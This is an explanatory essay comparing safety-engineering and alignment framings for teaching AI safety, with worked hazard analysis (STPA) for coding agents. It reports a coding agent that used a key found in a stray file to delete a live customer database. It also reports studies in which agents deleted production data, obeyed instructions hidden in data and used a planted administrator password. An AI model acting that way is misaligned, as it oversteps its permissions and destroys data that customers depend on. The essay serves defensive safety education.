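# Teaching AI Safety as Safety Engineering or as the Alignment of Agents

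## What are the two ways of framing AI safety in a course?

AI safety is the study of how AI causes harm and how people can prevent it. Courses frame the subject in two ways. In the system-level framing, harm comes from the whole arrangement of technology, people, organizations and rules in which an AI system works. In the agent-centred framing, harm comes from an AI system that competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

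An accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, fits both framings. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the company was using Cursor, a coding tool running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. On April 24, 2026, Cursor was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a block of storage at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using a digital key it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and wiped the live customer database. Some rental firms could not find records for customers arriving to pick up cars. Railway later restored the data.

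An instructor who teaches alignment would begin by asking why the agent treated deletion as a reasonable step toward an unrelated repair, even though PocketOS had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's view that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, and that this interpretation can drift.

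An instructor who teaches safety engineering would begin by asking why a key in a stray file gave access to the customer's whole account, and why Railway's programming interface deleted the storage at once when its dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo the same action. Abdelwahab answers these questions too. Railway offered keys with narrower access, but the easiest way to create a key gave it more access than the work required, and the agent had reached an older part of the interface that lacked the newer protections. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards for those connections, rather than the agent or the interface alone. Customer and provider each had an interest in who was blamed, but their accounts of the main events agree, and both instructors have something to explain in those events.

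### Five basic terms

An *agent* is an AI system that chooses actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. Cursor acted as an agent when it searched files, picked up a key and sent a command to another company's servers.

*Alignment* is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its designers or users intend. For example, a well-aligned coding agent told to repair a test environment will not delete the live database, even if that would clear the error message.

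A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what people want. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Output is the proxy for profit, and the owner goes bankrupt because the factory makes a huge number of bottles that nobody will buy.

A *hazard* is a state of a system that leads to a loss when conditions in the environment are unfavourable. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) takes this definition from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose work most system-level teaching draws on. The all-access key at PocketOS was a hazard for as long as it was in that file, even on days when nothing happened.

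A *sociotechnical system* is one whose behaviour depends on how technology, people and institutions interact. Dobbe's example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a risk-scoring system, the officials who relied on it and a legal process with weak protections combined to label more than 26,000 families as frauds.

### Four contrasts

| | System-level framing | Agent-centred framing |
|---|---|---|
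| Unit studied | Technology, people, organizations and rules together | An AI agent and the goal it pursues |
| Usual cause of harm | Unsafe interactions, poor design, poor management | Competent pursuit of an unintended goal |
| Usual remedy | Design the hazard out, or constrain the whole system | Better objectives and training, then testing and monitoring |
| Evidence that counts | Hazard analysis and accident investigation | Experiments on models and formal argument |

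Which statements about safety make sense depends on the unit of analysis. Leveson (2013) argues in *An Introduction to System Safety* that engineers can measure a valve's reliability, the probability that it will do what its specification requires, but cannot call the valve safe without knowing the spacecraft around it. By contrast, Großmann (2026) observes in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment researchers typically treat alignment as a property of an individual AI system.

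An experiment on teams of agents suggests that the unit of analysis matters in practice. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks, some for a simulated consultancy and some for a simulated software company. The teams met business goals better than the single agents did but followed their developers' rules of conduct less closely. When a team divided a task, agents with a narrow piece of it overlooked ethical limits that applied to the whole, and agents that behaved well failed to correct the others. Here alignment researchers made the same point as Leveson's valve example. The agent-centred framing can therefore extend to groups of models, though a single model is its natural starting point.

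Leveson usually illustrates the causes of harm with the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe lost on arrival in 1999. Every component worked as specified, but the interaction between the sensors in the landing legs and the software that shut down the descent engines caused the loss. She adds that in most accidents involving software, the software does exactly what its programmers intended, so making it more reliable would not have helped.

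Teachers of alignment look for a different kind of mismatch. In specification gaming, the system satisfies the objective its designers wrote down, but in a way they did not want. In goal misgeneralization, the system learns a goal that fits its training but diverges from the intended one elsewhere. Großmann warns against inferring either one from the damage, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none. Labeling every bad outcome "misalignment" makes the term a synonym for failure rather than a claim that can be tested. By that standard, the PocketOS deletion does not establish what goal the agent had.

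Each framing leads to a remedy for the cause it identifies. After the accident, Railway changed its interface so that every deletion waits 48 hours, which protects customers from a confused agent, a malicious one or a tired employee. System safety engineers would rather have made that change earlier. Leveson estimates that 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant design decisions are made in the first stages of a project, and protection added afterwards usually costs more and works less well. The agent-centred remedy is to change the agent. Developers train models on human judgments of their answers, or on feedback that another model generates from written principles, and then test and monitor the result. Großmann points out that all of these methods rely on proxies, because a finite set of judgments or principles has to stand in for what people want in situations that nobody listed. Dobbe concludes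 from the system-level view that engineers should expect the model to fail and should focus their scrutiny on the safeguards around it.

Engineers in the system-level tradition get their evidence by analysing a design for hazards before it runs and investigating accidents afterwards. They distrust a single probability of failure. Leveson objects that such a figure usually leaves out causes nobody has numbers for, such as design errors and bad management decisions, and that it encourages complacency. Alignment researchers put more weight on controlled trials, in which they run the same situation many times on one or more models. They have reason to be wary of a single incident. When Crane asked Cursor what had happened, it wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, but Live Science cautions that a model produces such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation, so the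 confession is weak evidence of why it acted.

These habits of evidence affect what anyone can find out. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, note that tests of agent safety mostly vary the model and keep its surroundings fixed. They varied both, running six small models through tasks with hidden dangers on nine kinds of database, in 9,468 trials. With the databases in their default setup, the share of trials that ended in permanent loss ranged from zero to 15 percent depending on the database, and from 3 to 16.8 percent depending on the model. The models were far weaker than Cursor's, and more than half of the losses involved only a backup copy of one table, so the percentages will not apply to a company like PocketOS. But a researcher who varied only the model would have missed the differences between databases, which were about as large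 as those between models.

General databases of AI incidents also do not consistently record the credentials, tool access and delegated authority that let a model's behaviour cause damage. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 events, was created for this reason.

### Where the framings come from

System safety grew out of American military aviation and missiles. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, recounts that the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966 and blamed most of the accidents on pilots. Its new liquid-fuelled missiles had no pilots to blame when they exploded. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles exploded in their silos within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. In one silo, engineers had designed the missile elevator's counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to fire it, and nobody had considered that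 crews would also need to lower one. On the first attempt to do so, the missile fell when the drive failed to hold it over the last five feet.

Before system safety, each designer was responsible for his own part, and problems between the parts went unnoticed. The Air Force issued the first specification for system safety in 1962, and the Defense Department made it a general standard in 1969. NASA built a similar programme after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. These programmes' methods were harder to apply to software. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson argues that older accident models, which were made to explain the failure of physical devices, account poorly for software and organizational culture. She developed STAMP to replace them, and based a method of hazard analysis, STPA, on it.

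An early source of the agent-centred framing is Wiener's 1960 article. Checkers programs could by then beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning, and Wiener took this as proof that a machine can escape its maker's effective control. He imagined a machine that learned to direct a nuclear war from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine could win on points even though the country did not survive. In the same article, Wiener also made an argument that a safety engineer would recognize. Human control depends on feedback, and an operator who gets information too late will not know when to switch the machine off.

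The name "alignment" came much later. A discussion on the web forum LessWrong, *when was the term ai alignment coined*, traces it to work in 2014 by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studied the goals of AI systems more capable than people. The field that formed around the word drew on decision theory, economics and machine learning, and took little from the engineers who had investigated the missile silos.

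### Three names for the system-level framing

Syllabuses describe system-level teaching as "safety engineering", "complex systems" or "sociotechnical". The traditions overlap, but they train different habits.

Safety engineering has several schools, and system safety is only one of them. According to Leveson, designers of commercial aircraft give each component a target failure rate and correct the design after each accident, which works because aircraft designs change slowly. Nuclear engineers rely on defence in depth, which means several barriers, any one of which can stop an accident. They calculate very low accident probabilities by assuming that the barriers fail independently, but this assumption no longer holds once software replaces physical devices. A course built on failure rates and redundancy therefore teaches safety engineering, but it leaves out the lessons system safety drew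 from the missile programmes.

Complex-systems research studies behaviour that arises from interaction and feedback and that no single part shows alone. It need not involve engineering, since it also covers markets and societies that nobody designed. Großmann draws on this tradition to argue that a society of people and AI systems can go badly wrong even when every AI system in it is aligned. This argument is harder to act on than a hazard analysis because a society has no design team to which an engineer could give a new requirement.

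Scholars who call their work sociotechnical also consider institutions and ask who is harmed. For example, police forces have used machine-learning models to predict crime, and engineers have tried to make the predictions fair by adjusting the models' outputs. Dobbe explains that this falls short because the unfairness comes from police practice, which the engineers didn't adjust. Officers who already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily keep making more arrests there, and those arrests become the data for the next model. Dobbe's proposal combines the traditions by applying the engineer's idea of a safety constraint to laws, organizations and workplace culture as well as to machines.

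### Why a course has to choose

An instructor with a dozen weekly meetings cannot teach both framings in depth. For one chapter, which places AI safety within safety engineering, Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, recommends whole books by Leveson and by Charles Perrow, a sociologist of accidents, and two more on rare and extreme events. Students who are to train and test an agent themselves need mathematics and programming, and those take weeks as well. Something has to come first and get most of the time. (Whether the name "AI safety" properly belongs to one of the framings is a separate dispute.)

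Some evidence suggests that a field's first concern continues to shape its research. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) compared the histories of three research fields. AI safety researchers began with the fear of human extinction and turned to forecasting and to aligning the goals of AI with human values. Researchers on fairness in machine learning began with inequality and produced mathematical criteria for fairness. Engineers of robots and other automated machines that work alongside people began with physical accidents and asked whether they could keep a machine within safe limits. All three groups studied how technology and society interact, but they exchanged few ideas. The paper's account of AI safety is somewhat dated, since alignment researchers now also study ordinary office work, as Shen and colleagues did.

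Andrus and colleagues compared research fields, not classrooms, so applying their finding to students is an inference, though a plausible one. A student who first studied a machine with the wrong goal will probably search the PocketOS logs for the agent's reasoning, while one who first studied a missile silo will probably want to know who issued the key.

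## What does a safety-engineering course teach?

Safety-engineering courses teach students to work out how a system could cause harm and to change its design before it does. Three American examples are a semester-long course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a week-long course for working engineers at the University of Southern California (USC), and one lecture in a software course at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU).

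### What students read and produce

MIT's System Safety course (16.63J for undergraduates, 16.863J for graduates) begins with accidents. According to the fall 2012 syllabus, students first watched a film about the 2002 collision of two aircraft near Überlingen, Germany. They then looked for the causes of an accident themselves and presented their findings. After that, they heard a lecture on hindsight bias, the tendency to judge people by what everyone knows after the event. Over the semester, students analysed accident reports, applied traditional methods of hazard analysis, carried out an STPA in stages and used it in design. The last two sessions covered the Challenger space shuttle and the management of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. Thirteen assignments made up half the grade, and the two exams and the final project each made up a sixth.

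The spring 2016 reading list on MIT OpenCourseWare is mostly by Leveson, and it draws on her books *Safeware* (1995) and *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) for most of its 26 sessions. Students in 2012 learned the traditional methods before STAMP, but students in 2016 met STAMP in the fourth session and the traditional methods in the eighth, so they already knew Leveson's objections when they reached the older methods. The course is coherent, but its students hear about the traditional methods mainly from Leveson, the best-known critic of those methods.

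USC's *Artificial Intelligence System Safety (AISYS)*, scheduled for March 2026, lasts four and a half days and costs $3,300. It is for engineers and managers who develop or approve systems that use machine learning and who already know system safety. Much of the outline explains the technology, from data preparation to self-driving vehicles and agents. The rest covers risk assessment, hazard analysis, the testing of language models and company policy. The outline lists no readings or assignments. One stated aim is to establish that AI is "just another tool in a suite of software functionalities", a view few teachers of alignment would accept.

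In fall 2024, CMU's *Machine Learning in Production* had a single lecture on safety. Students read a paper on practical safety methods for self-driving cars and worked on exercises in groups during class. One exercise was about what could go wrong when doctors dictate prescriptions to a transcription service, and another was about a camera that checks whether something is blocking a train door. The teachers, Sherry Wu and Christian Kästner, also covered alignment, which they presented as a requirements problem in which developers have to find out whom a system affects and which side effects it must avoid. In their slides, they told students that existential risk is not a real concern for the kind of product the course considers.

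### Methods that follow a chain of events

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system and works forward. For each part, an engineer writes down how it could fail, what would follow and how anyone would notice. They then score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), a study of safety methods for machine learning, explains that multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number. Suppose a nightly backup could fail without anyone noticing, and an engineer rates this 9 out of 10 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 8 for difficulty of detection. The risk priority number is 9 × 3 × 8 = 216, so this failure needs attention before one that scores 100. For a machine-learning component, CMU students always enter "wrong prediction" as a failure mode, although this is a very coarse description,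 according to the course slides.

Fault tree analysis works backward from an accident. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised it in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, according to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015). The engineer puts the accident at the top of the tree, uses "and" and "or" to join the events below it that could cause it, and continues down to events that need no further explanation. The smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the accident show where the design is weakest.

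For example, a company permanently loses its bookings if something deletes the live database and nobody can restore a backup. If each event has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in a given year, and the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. At PocketOS they were not independent. Kaya and colleagues note that the deleted storage volume also held backups, so one command removed both the database and those backups. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail for one shared reason. A fault tree can show this only if the engineer knows where the backups are.

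A bow tie diagram combines the two directions. The middle shows the moment of lost control, such as the deletion of the database. Possible causes fan out to the left, and consequences to the right. The engineer draws barriers on both sides. Narrow credentials and approval steps might prevent the deletion, while backups and a paper list of bookings would limit the damage.

The psychologist James Reason developed the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes in it. Some holes are mistakes by the people on duty, and others are weaknesses that managers or designers left years earlier. An accident happens when the holes line up. The model is a good argument for defence in depth, but it is no guide to where an engineer should look for the holes.

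Leveson objects that all of these methods present an accident as a chain of events, usually starting with something that breaks. They therefore tend to miss accidents in which no component fails. Thomas (2024), an MIT engineer who works with her, describes such an accident for a spacecraft like the Mars Polar Lander. A sensor registers vibration in the unfolding legs as a touchdown, so the computer switches off the thrusters in mid-air. An FMEA of the sensor would cover what happens when it breaks, but here it is working normally.

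An engineer can easily draw a fault tree for this crash afterwards, with the false signal at the bottom. To draw it beforehand, somebody has to think of the interaction, and the CMU slides point out that FMEA looks at single components without their interactions. Leveson's objection is strongest as a claim about what a method prompts people to look for. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, rejected FMEA, fault trees and bow ties for similar reasons when they analysed a coding agent inside an AI company. A gradual loss of control over such an agent might involve no broken part and no identifiable trigger.

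### STAMP

Leveson's alternative, STAMP, treats safety as a control problem. Engineers first state safety constraints, such as "the thrusters must stay on until the craft has landed". They then identify the controllers that enforce each constraint, which can be people, programs or organizations. A controller acts on a process through control actions and receives feedback about it. Its process model is its current picture of the process, and its control algorithm is how it chooses an action given that picture. The lander's computer followed its control algorithm correctly, but its process model wrongly placed the craft on the ground.

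Controllers form a hierarchy, called the safety control structure, in which each level constrains the one below. A pilot controls an aircraft, an airline controls how its pilots work, and a regulator controls the airline. An accident happens when the structure as a whole fails to enforce a constraint. Broken parts can cause this, but so can the flawed requirements, design errors and unsafe interactions listed in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis STPA* (Thomas, 2024). The structure can also weaken over time. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025), a machine-learning researcher's account of Leveson's approach, gives budget cuts and staff reductions as examples of what a controller must detect and compensate for. Here safety engineering overlaps with research on safety culture, the shared habits that shape how an organization treats risk.

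### STPA for a coding agent

STPA turns this model into a procedure. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is the standard guide to its four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions and identify loss scenarios. The example below applies them to an invented company that provides booking software to car rental firms. Its developers use a coding agent that can reach the production database, the live one that customers depend on. The example follows templates in *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), which adapts STPA for AI.

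The analysts begin with losses, which are things the people involved cannot accept losing:

- L1: Customers permanently lose their booking records.
- L2: Customers cannot serve people who arrive to pick up a car.
- L3: Outsiders see personal data.
- L4: Customers stop trusting the company.

Next they draw a boundary around what the company can control. This takes in its staff, the agent's instructions and permissions, the database, the backups and the settings at the cloud provider. It leaves out the training of the model, which the company bought from someone else. An analyst at the model's developer would put training inside the boundary. Within its own boundary, the company identifies three hazards:

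- H1: Production data is missing or wrong. (L1, L2, L4)
- H2: No intact copy of production data exists beyond the agent's reach. (L1, L4)
- H3: Personal data is in a place where unauthorized people can read it. (L3, L4)

Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, so H1 becomes the requirement that production data stay complete and correct. Carlucci and colleagues add a second level of constraint in case the first fails, which requires the company to notice missing data and restore it before customers need it.

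The second step is a diagram of the safety control structure, with commands running down and feedback running up. A table can hold the same information:

| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Developers | Set rules for using agents, pay for backups | Incident reports, progress reports |
| Developer | Coding agent | Assign tasks, issue credentials, approve commands, cut off access | The agent's reports, activity logs |
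| Coding agent | Database | Read, change and delete data | Query results, error messages |
| Cloud provider | Storage | Carry out, delay or refuse a deletion | Account activity, support requests |

Drawing the control structure can itself reveal a problem. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a real team in which three developers had turned off the approval of individual commands because it slowed them down. Their working environments also held credentials for production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables in production. Both were scratch tables that the developers meant to rebuild, so no data was lost and the company did not treat the deletions as security incidents. A search for failures would have found none, but a drawing of the control structure shows that, without the approval step, nothing independent is left between the agent and the data.

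In the third step, analysts take each control action and ask how it could lead to a hazard. STPA distinguishes four types of unsafe control action. The controller may not give a command that safety requires, or may give one that is unsafe in the circumstances. It may give a command too early, too late or in the wrong order. And if the action continues over time, it may stop too soon or last too long. The table applies all four types to two control actions:

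| Type | The agent deletes data | The developer cuts off the agent's access |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Old customer records stay in a test copy that contractors can read (H3) | The agent keeps its access while it runs commands nobody expected (H1) |
| Given | The agent deletes production storage during a task about the test environment (H1, H2) | Access ends halfway through a transfer, which leaves some records in each place (H1) |
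| Wrong time or order | The agent deletes an old table before anyone has checked the new copy (H1) | Access ends after the deletion has finished (H1) |
| Too short or too long | A clean-up of expired bookings runs on into current ones (H1) | The developer restores access before anyone knows the cause (H1) |

This is where STPA differs most from a list of failures. Cutting off the agent's access seems safe, but a developer who does it during a transfer can damage the data.

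In the fourth step, students ask why each unsafe action might happen. The agent that deletes production storage while working on the test environment may have a wrong process model because the two environments look alike. Kaya and colleagues saw this happen with Valkey, one of the databases they tested. They had put production data in the section where every connection starts, and in 23 of the 57 trials with losses, a command meant for the test data emptied production instead. Alternatively, the control algorithm may be at fault if the agent picks deletion to clear an error message. An alignment course would spend weeks on that possibility, but here it is one scenario among several. The credential may also allow more than the task needs.

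Other scenarios explain why the developer acts too late. The agent's report may never arrive. Kaya and colleagues found that in at least 20 percent of the trials in which agents did damage, the agent left no usable account of it, mostly because it had run out of turns. The alarm may also be too slow. Carlucci and colleagues found a monitoring delay of 30 minutes in the public documents they used to model an AI company, while the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Because beginners often get stuck when building scenarios, *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write them and check them for gaps.

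From these scenarios the analysts derive requirements:

1. Credentials for the test environment must not work in production.
2. The database must refuse commands from the agent that delete whole tables.
3. At least one backup must be where none of the agent's credentials work, and staff must practise restoring it.
4. The provider must hold every deletion of production storage for a fixed period.
5. A log that the agent cannot alter must alert a developer before that period ends.

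None of them depends on the agent behaving well. Real incidents support the third in particular. Kaya and colleagues describe an agent working for the online course provider DataTalks.Club that deleted a production database and its automatic backups in February 2026. The data was restored a day later from an internal copy held by the cloud provider's support team. In scripted tests without an AI model, the same researchers found that the minimum backup recommended by the makers of four common databases reversed every loss of protected data.

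The second requirement is weaker than it looks. When Kaya and colleagues limited the agents' permissions, the agents could no longer delete whole tables, but on most of the databases they could still delete individual records. On four of the eight databases, losses of original records hardly changed. Between a third and a little over half of those losses happened because the agents obeyed instructions of the kind someone might hide in the data. Restricted agents also sometimes found an administrator's password that the researchers had planted in a table, and used it in 24 of 4,032 trials. The analysts would therefore add a limit on bulk changes and a ban on storing passwords in the database. Revising requirements like this is a normal part of STPA, since a requirement is a design decision that can be wrong.

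### What trials of hazard analysis show

The best controlled evidence on STPA comes from a study of non-AI software. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 students apply FMEA, fault trees and STPA to software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. The students identified more distinct safety requirements with STPA but took longer. They found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. This supports teaching STPA to beginners, although a count of requirements does not show which ones would have prevented an accident.

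Early trials on AI also showed how much work these methods take. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to three stages in the development of image generators, and each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compared standard STPA with DeepSTPA, an extension that also covers how developers build a model and what its parts do. DeepSTPA identified hazards that standard STPA missed, but it was more complex and took longer. DeepSTPA's inventors made the comparison themselves, so it is weaker evidence than an independent test.

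Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on an early warning system for infections in premature babies, an automated insulin pump and image generators for artists. They found that its steps worked for all three, with some changes. They widened the list of losses to include privacy and creativity, and allowed for components that switch roles. For example, a warning system that advises a doctor becomes a controller if the hospital requires the doctor to follow it. They also added a kind of loss scenario that traditional STPA rarely considers, in which an update gives a model new abilities that its safeguards don't cover.

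The wider analysis can find hazards that tests of the model alone could miss. In the warning system, for example, the model's accuracy could be acceptable and a baby could still die if a doctor misunderstood an alarm. Rismani and colleagues checked the hazards they identified against the literature and with experts, and improved their guide after trying it with graduate students. They did not compare the students' results with those of a group using another method. None of the three systems they analyzed was an agent like those that write code or use a company's databases.

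Two studies from 2026 did examine such agents. Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with two related methods and found, among other things, that public safety documents name someone with authority to widen a model's use but nobody with authority to narrow it. They worked from published material and could not confirm that the hazards they identified occur inside any company. They also warn that other analysts would probably produce a different list.

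*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Kästner, who teaches the CMU course, applies STPA to an agent that reschedules a meeting and reveals a private medical appointment in its email to colleagues. The researchers derived a requirement about private information and rewrote it as an exact rule that software outside the agent can enforce. In a mathematical model of the system, a checking program found leaks without the rule and none with it. The team had not yet built the enforcement software for real agents, and the rule works only if someone has labelled private data correctly.

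Language models now also help with the analysis itself. Carlucci and colleagues used one to suggest loss scenarios, which they treated as candidates. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such tools and identified hazards such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis, or a report that goes out before anyone has resolved its errors.

The trials show that STPA leads analysts to plausible hazards that tests of a model alone would miss, but none measured whether teams using it had fewer accidents. Teachers have still adopted it for AI. In a webcast, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI, 2026) introduced engineers to STPA as a way to analyse AI systems. A 2024 lecture at the university covers FMEA, fault trees and a related method, but not STPA.

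### Nines of reliability

Engineers often describe reliability by counting nines. A system that works 99 percent of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9 percent of the time has three. In general, if *p* is the failure rate,

number of nines = −log₁₀(*p*).

Each additional nine means ten times fewer failures.

The US National Academies' study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) compares an accuracy of 97.0 percent on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, with the error rate of one in a billion commonly required of safety-critical systems. The ImageNet result is a failure rate of 0.03, or about 1.5 nines, while the requirement is nine nines. The gap of 7.5 nines is a factor of 30 million.

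The comparison is rough, partly because the accuracy figure comes from a 2019 paper, though even a model with a thirtieth of the errors would have only three nines. The bigger problem is that ImageNet accuracy counts errors per image, while engineers often set safety targets per hour of operation. Dietterich, for example, gives an acceptable risk of death of 1 in 100 million hours for a truck on a freeway. A truck's camera records many images in an hour, and most mistakes about a single image hurt nobody. The two figures show how differently the two fields think about error, but they do not measure how dangerous a vehicle would be.

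The National Academies committee doubts that machine learning alone can close the gap and expects engineers to build reliable systems from less reliable parts. A car might combine its camera with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, or slow down when the model's uncertainty is high. If safeguards fail independently, their nines add up. Six safeguards with 1.5 nines each, a failure rate of about 3%, would reach nine nines, since 0.03⁶ is less than one in a billion. But the sum overstates reliability when fog blinds several sensors at once, or when an intelligent opponent looks for a case that defeats every safeguard.

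The number of nines in a figure like 99.99% measures reliability, not safety. The CMU slides give the example of a stronger gas tank, which is more reliable but can make the damage worse if an accident happens.

### Two engineering cultures

According to the National Academies, machine learning and safety engineering have different methods, standards and cultures, which researchers in the two fields will have to reconcile before machine learning can be used safely in physical systems. Safety engineers write a specification for each component and expect to trace an error to its cause. In machine learning, a set of training examples takes the place of the specification, and the cause of an error is often hard to find.

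Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, reports how committee members explained the difference between machine-learning researchers and safety engineers. Dietterich said that machine-learning researchers usually care about average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. George Pappas, the chair, said that when designing a system, safety engineers restrict where it may operate until they can show that it is safe there, whereas machine-learning researchers want a model that works everywhere.

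The committee called for a new engineering discipline that draws on both fields, concluding that neither could solve the problem by borrowing a few tools from the other. It recommended graduate courses that combine machine learning with system safety, security and the study of how people work with machines. Jonathan How, a committee member from MIT, said companies should also train the engineers they already employ. USC's course is an attempt to provide such training for people who know system safety, but it lasts four and a half days, which leaves little time for practice.

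The study covers much less than most people mean by AI safety. It examines physical harm to people, property and the environment from systems such as vehicles, medical robots and the power grid. It leaves out chatbots and other software-only systems, as well as wider AI safety concerns such as privacy and fairness, though the committee stresses that these concerns deserve urgent attention. USC similarly distinguishes "AI System Safety", which covers death, illness and damage, from "AI Safety", which it defines in terms of illegal, immoral or unethical outcomes. By these definitions, an agent that deletes a rental company's bookings falls largely outside the subject. CMU's lecture and the work of Rismani and colleagues use broader definitions that include it.

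Dietterich gives a practical reason why general-purpose AI is hard to fit into safety engineering. Safety engineers traditionally define the conditions in which a system will operate, then analyse the hazards of each situation. A general-purpose model has no such defined conditions, its abilities change often, and the companies and regulators responsible for controlling it are still learning how. He makes an exception for narrow uses. A coding agent with one database and a known set of tasks is narrow enough for the STPA above, though the general-purpose model inside it is not.

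## What do accident theory and the study of organizations and complex systems add?

A hazard analysis describes a system as it exists when analysts examine it. Sociologists who study accidents have asked whether anyone can foresee all the ways a complicated system might fail, and organizational researchers have asked what happens to its safeguards after the analysis ends. More recently, some AI researchers have added ideas from the study of complex systems.

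### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. He concluded, in a line quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), that "the system caused the accident, not the operators". In his view, two properties together make a system prone to such accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, define them as follows:

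- *Interactive complexity* means that the parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned, so that operators cannot see or quickly understand what is happening.
- *Tight coupling* means that a change in one part rapidly changes others, so that operators have little time to respond.

A university is complex, but its staff usually have time to fix problems. In a complex system that leaves little time to respond, small failures combine and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called the result a normal accident because it follows from the system's design and will happen sooner or later. He doubted that extra safeguards would help, since each one adds parts that can interact and encourages people to take more risks. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.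 Perrow concluded that societies should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

Other researchers thought this too pessimistic. Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous operations with good safety records, and called them high-reliability organizations. Karl Weick and others later described five habits these organizations share. Their members worry about failure, distrust simple explanations, watch daily operations closely, prepare to recover from surprises and defer to whoever has the relevant experience. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can stop a landing, and at least three people control the setting of the gear that catches the aircraft. Perrow considered such duplication a source of danger, but La Porte and Roberts thought it improved safety. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that every organization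 in the original project had taken many years to reach the performance the researchers observed. AI companies are mostly young and change their products often, so they have not had that much time to develop.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticizes both sides. Perrow rated nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. He rated manufacturing low, although many refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. He also admitted he might have judged an industry's complexity partly from its accident record, which would make the theory circular.

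In their view, Perrow's deeper mistake was to treat coupling as a fixed property of an industry, when engineers can choose it. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct a mistake. Perrow also considered only one remedy, redundancy, when engineers can often remove a hazard or simplify the design instead. Engineers don't have to foresee every accident, either. Dulac and colleagues point out that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing every way a ship might sink. Perrow's two conditions are still warnings to designers, but these arguments undermine his claim that accidents are inevitable.

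The record of the high-reliability organizations is hard to copy. The aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres were loosely coupled and used technology that their staff understood almost completely. Safety was central to their work, and in peacetime a carrier could postpone a risky landing with little consequence. A company with competitors and a release date would find delay harder. The researchers had also picked organizations with good records, so they could not tell whether less safe organizations had the same habits.

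Even the value of the sailor's authority to stop a landing depends on the setting. At sea, an aircraft that breaks off its landing usually flies into empty sky, but at busy airports, aircraft that did the same have come close to others taking off from a crossing runway. A developer who stops a coding agent halfway through a data transfer can likewise create a new danger.

### Leveson's current position

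Leveson's *Safety-III*, a paper on healthcare and other complex systems, is the latest statement of this view. Its title answers the psychologist Erik Hollnagel, whose "Safety-II" recommends studying how things go right as well as why they go wrong. Leveson's earlier *Safety III* (2020) had already called his approach a giant step backward. Her main objection is that studying successes does not show where danger begins. For example, hospitals used the Therac-25 radiation machine hundreds of times before it massively overdosed a patient.

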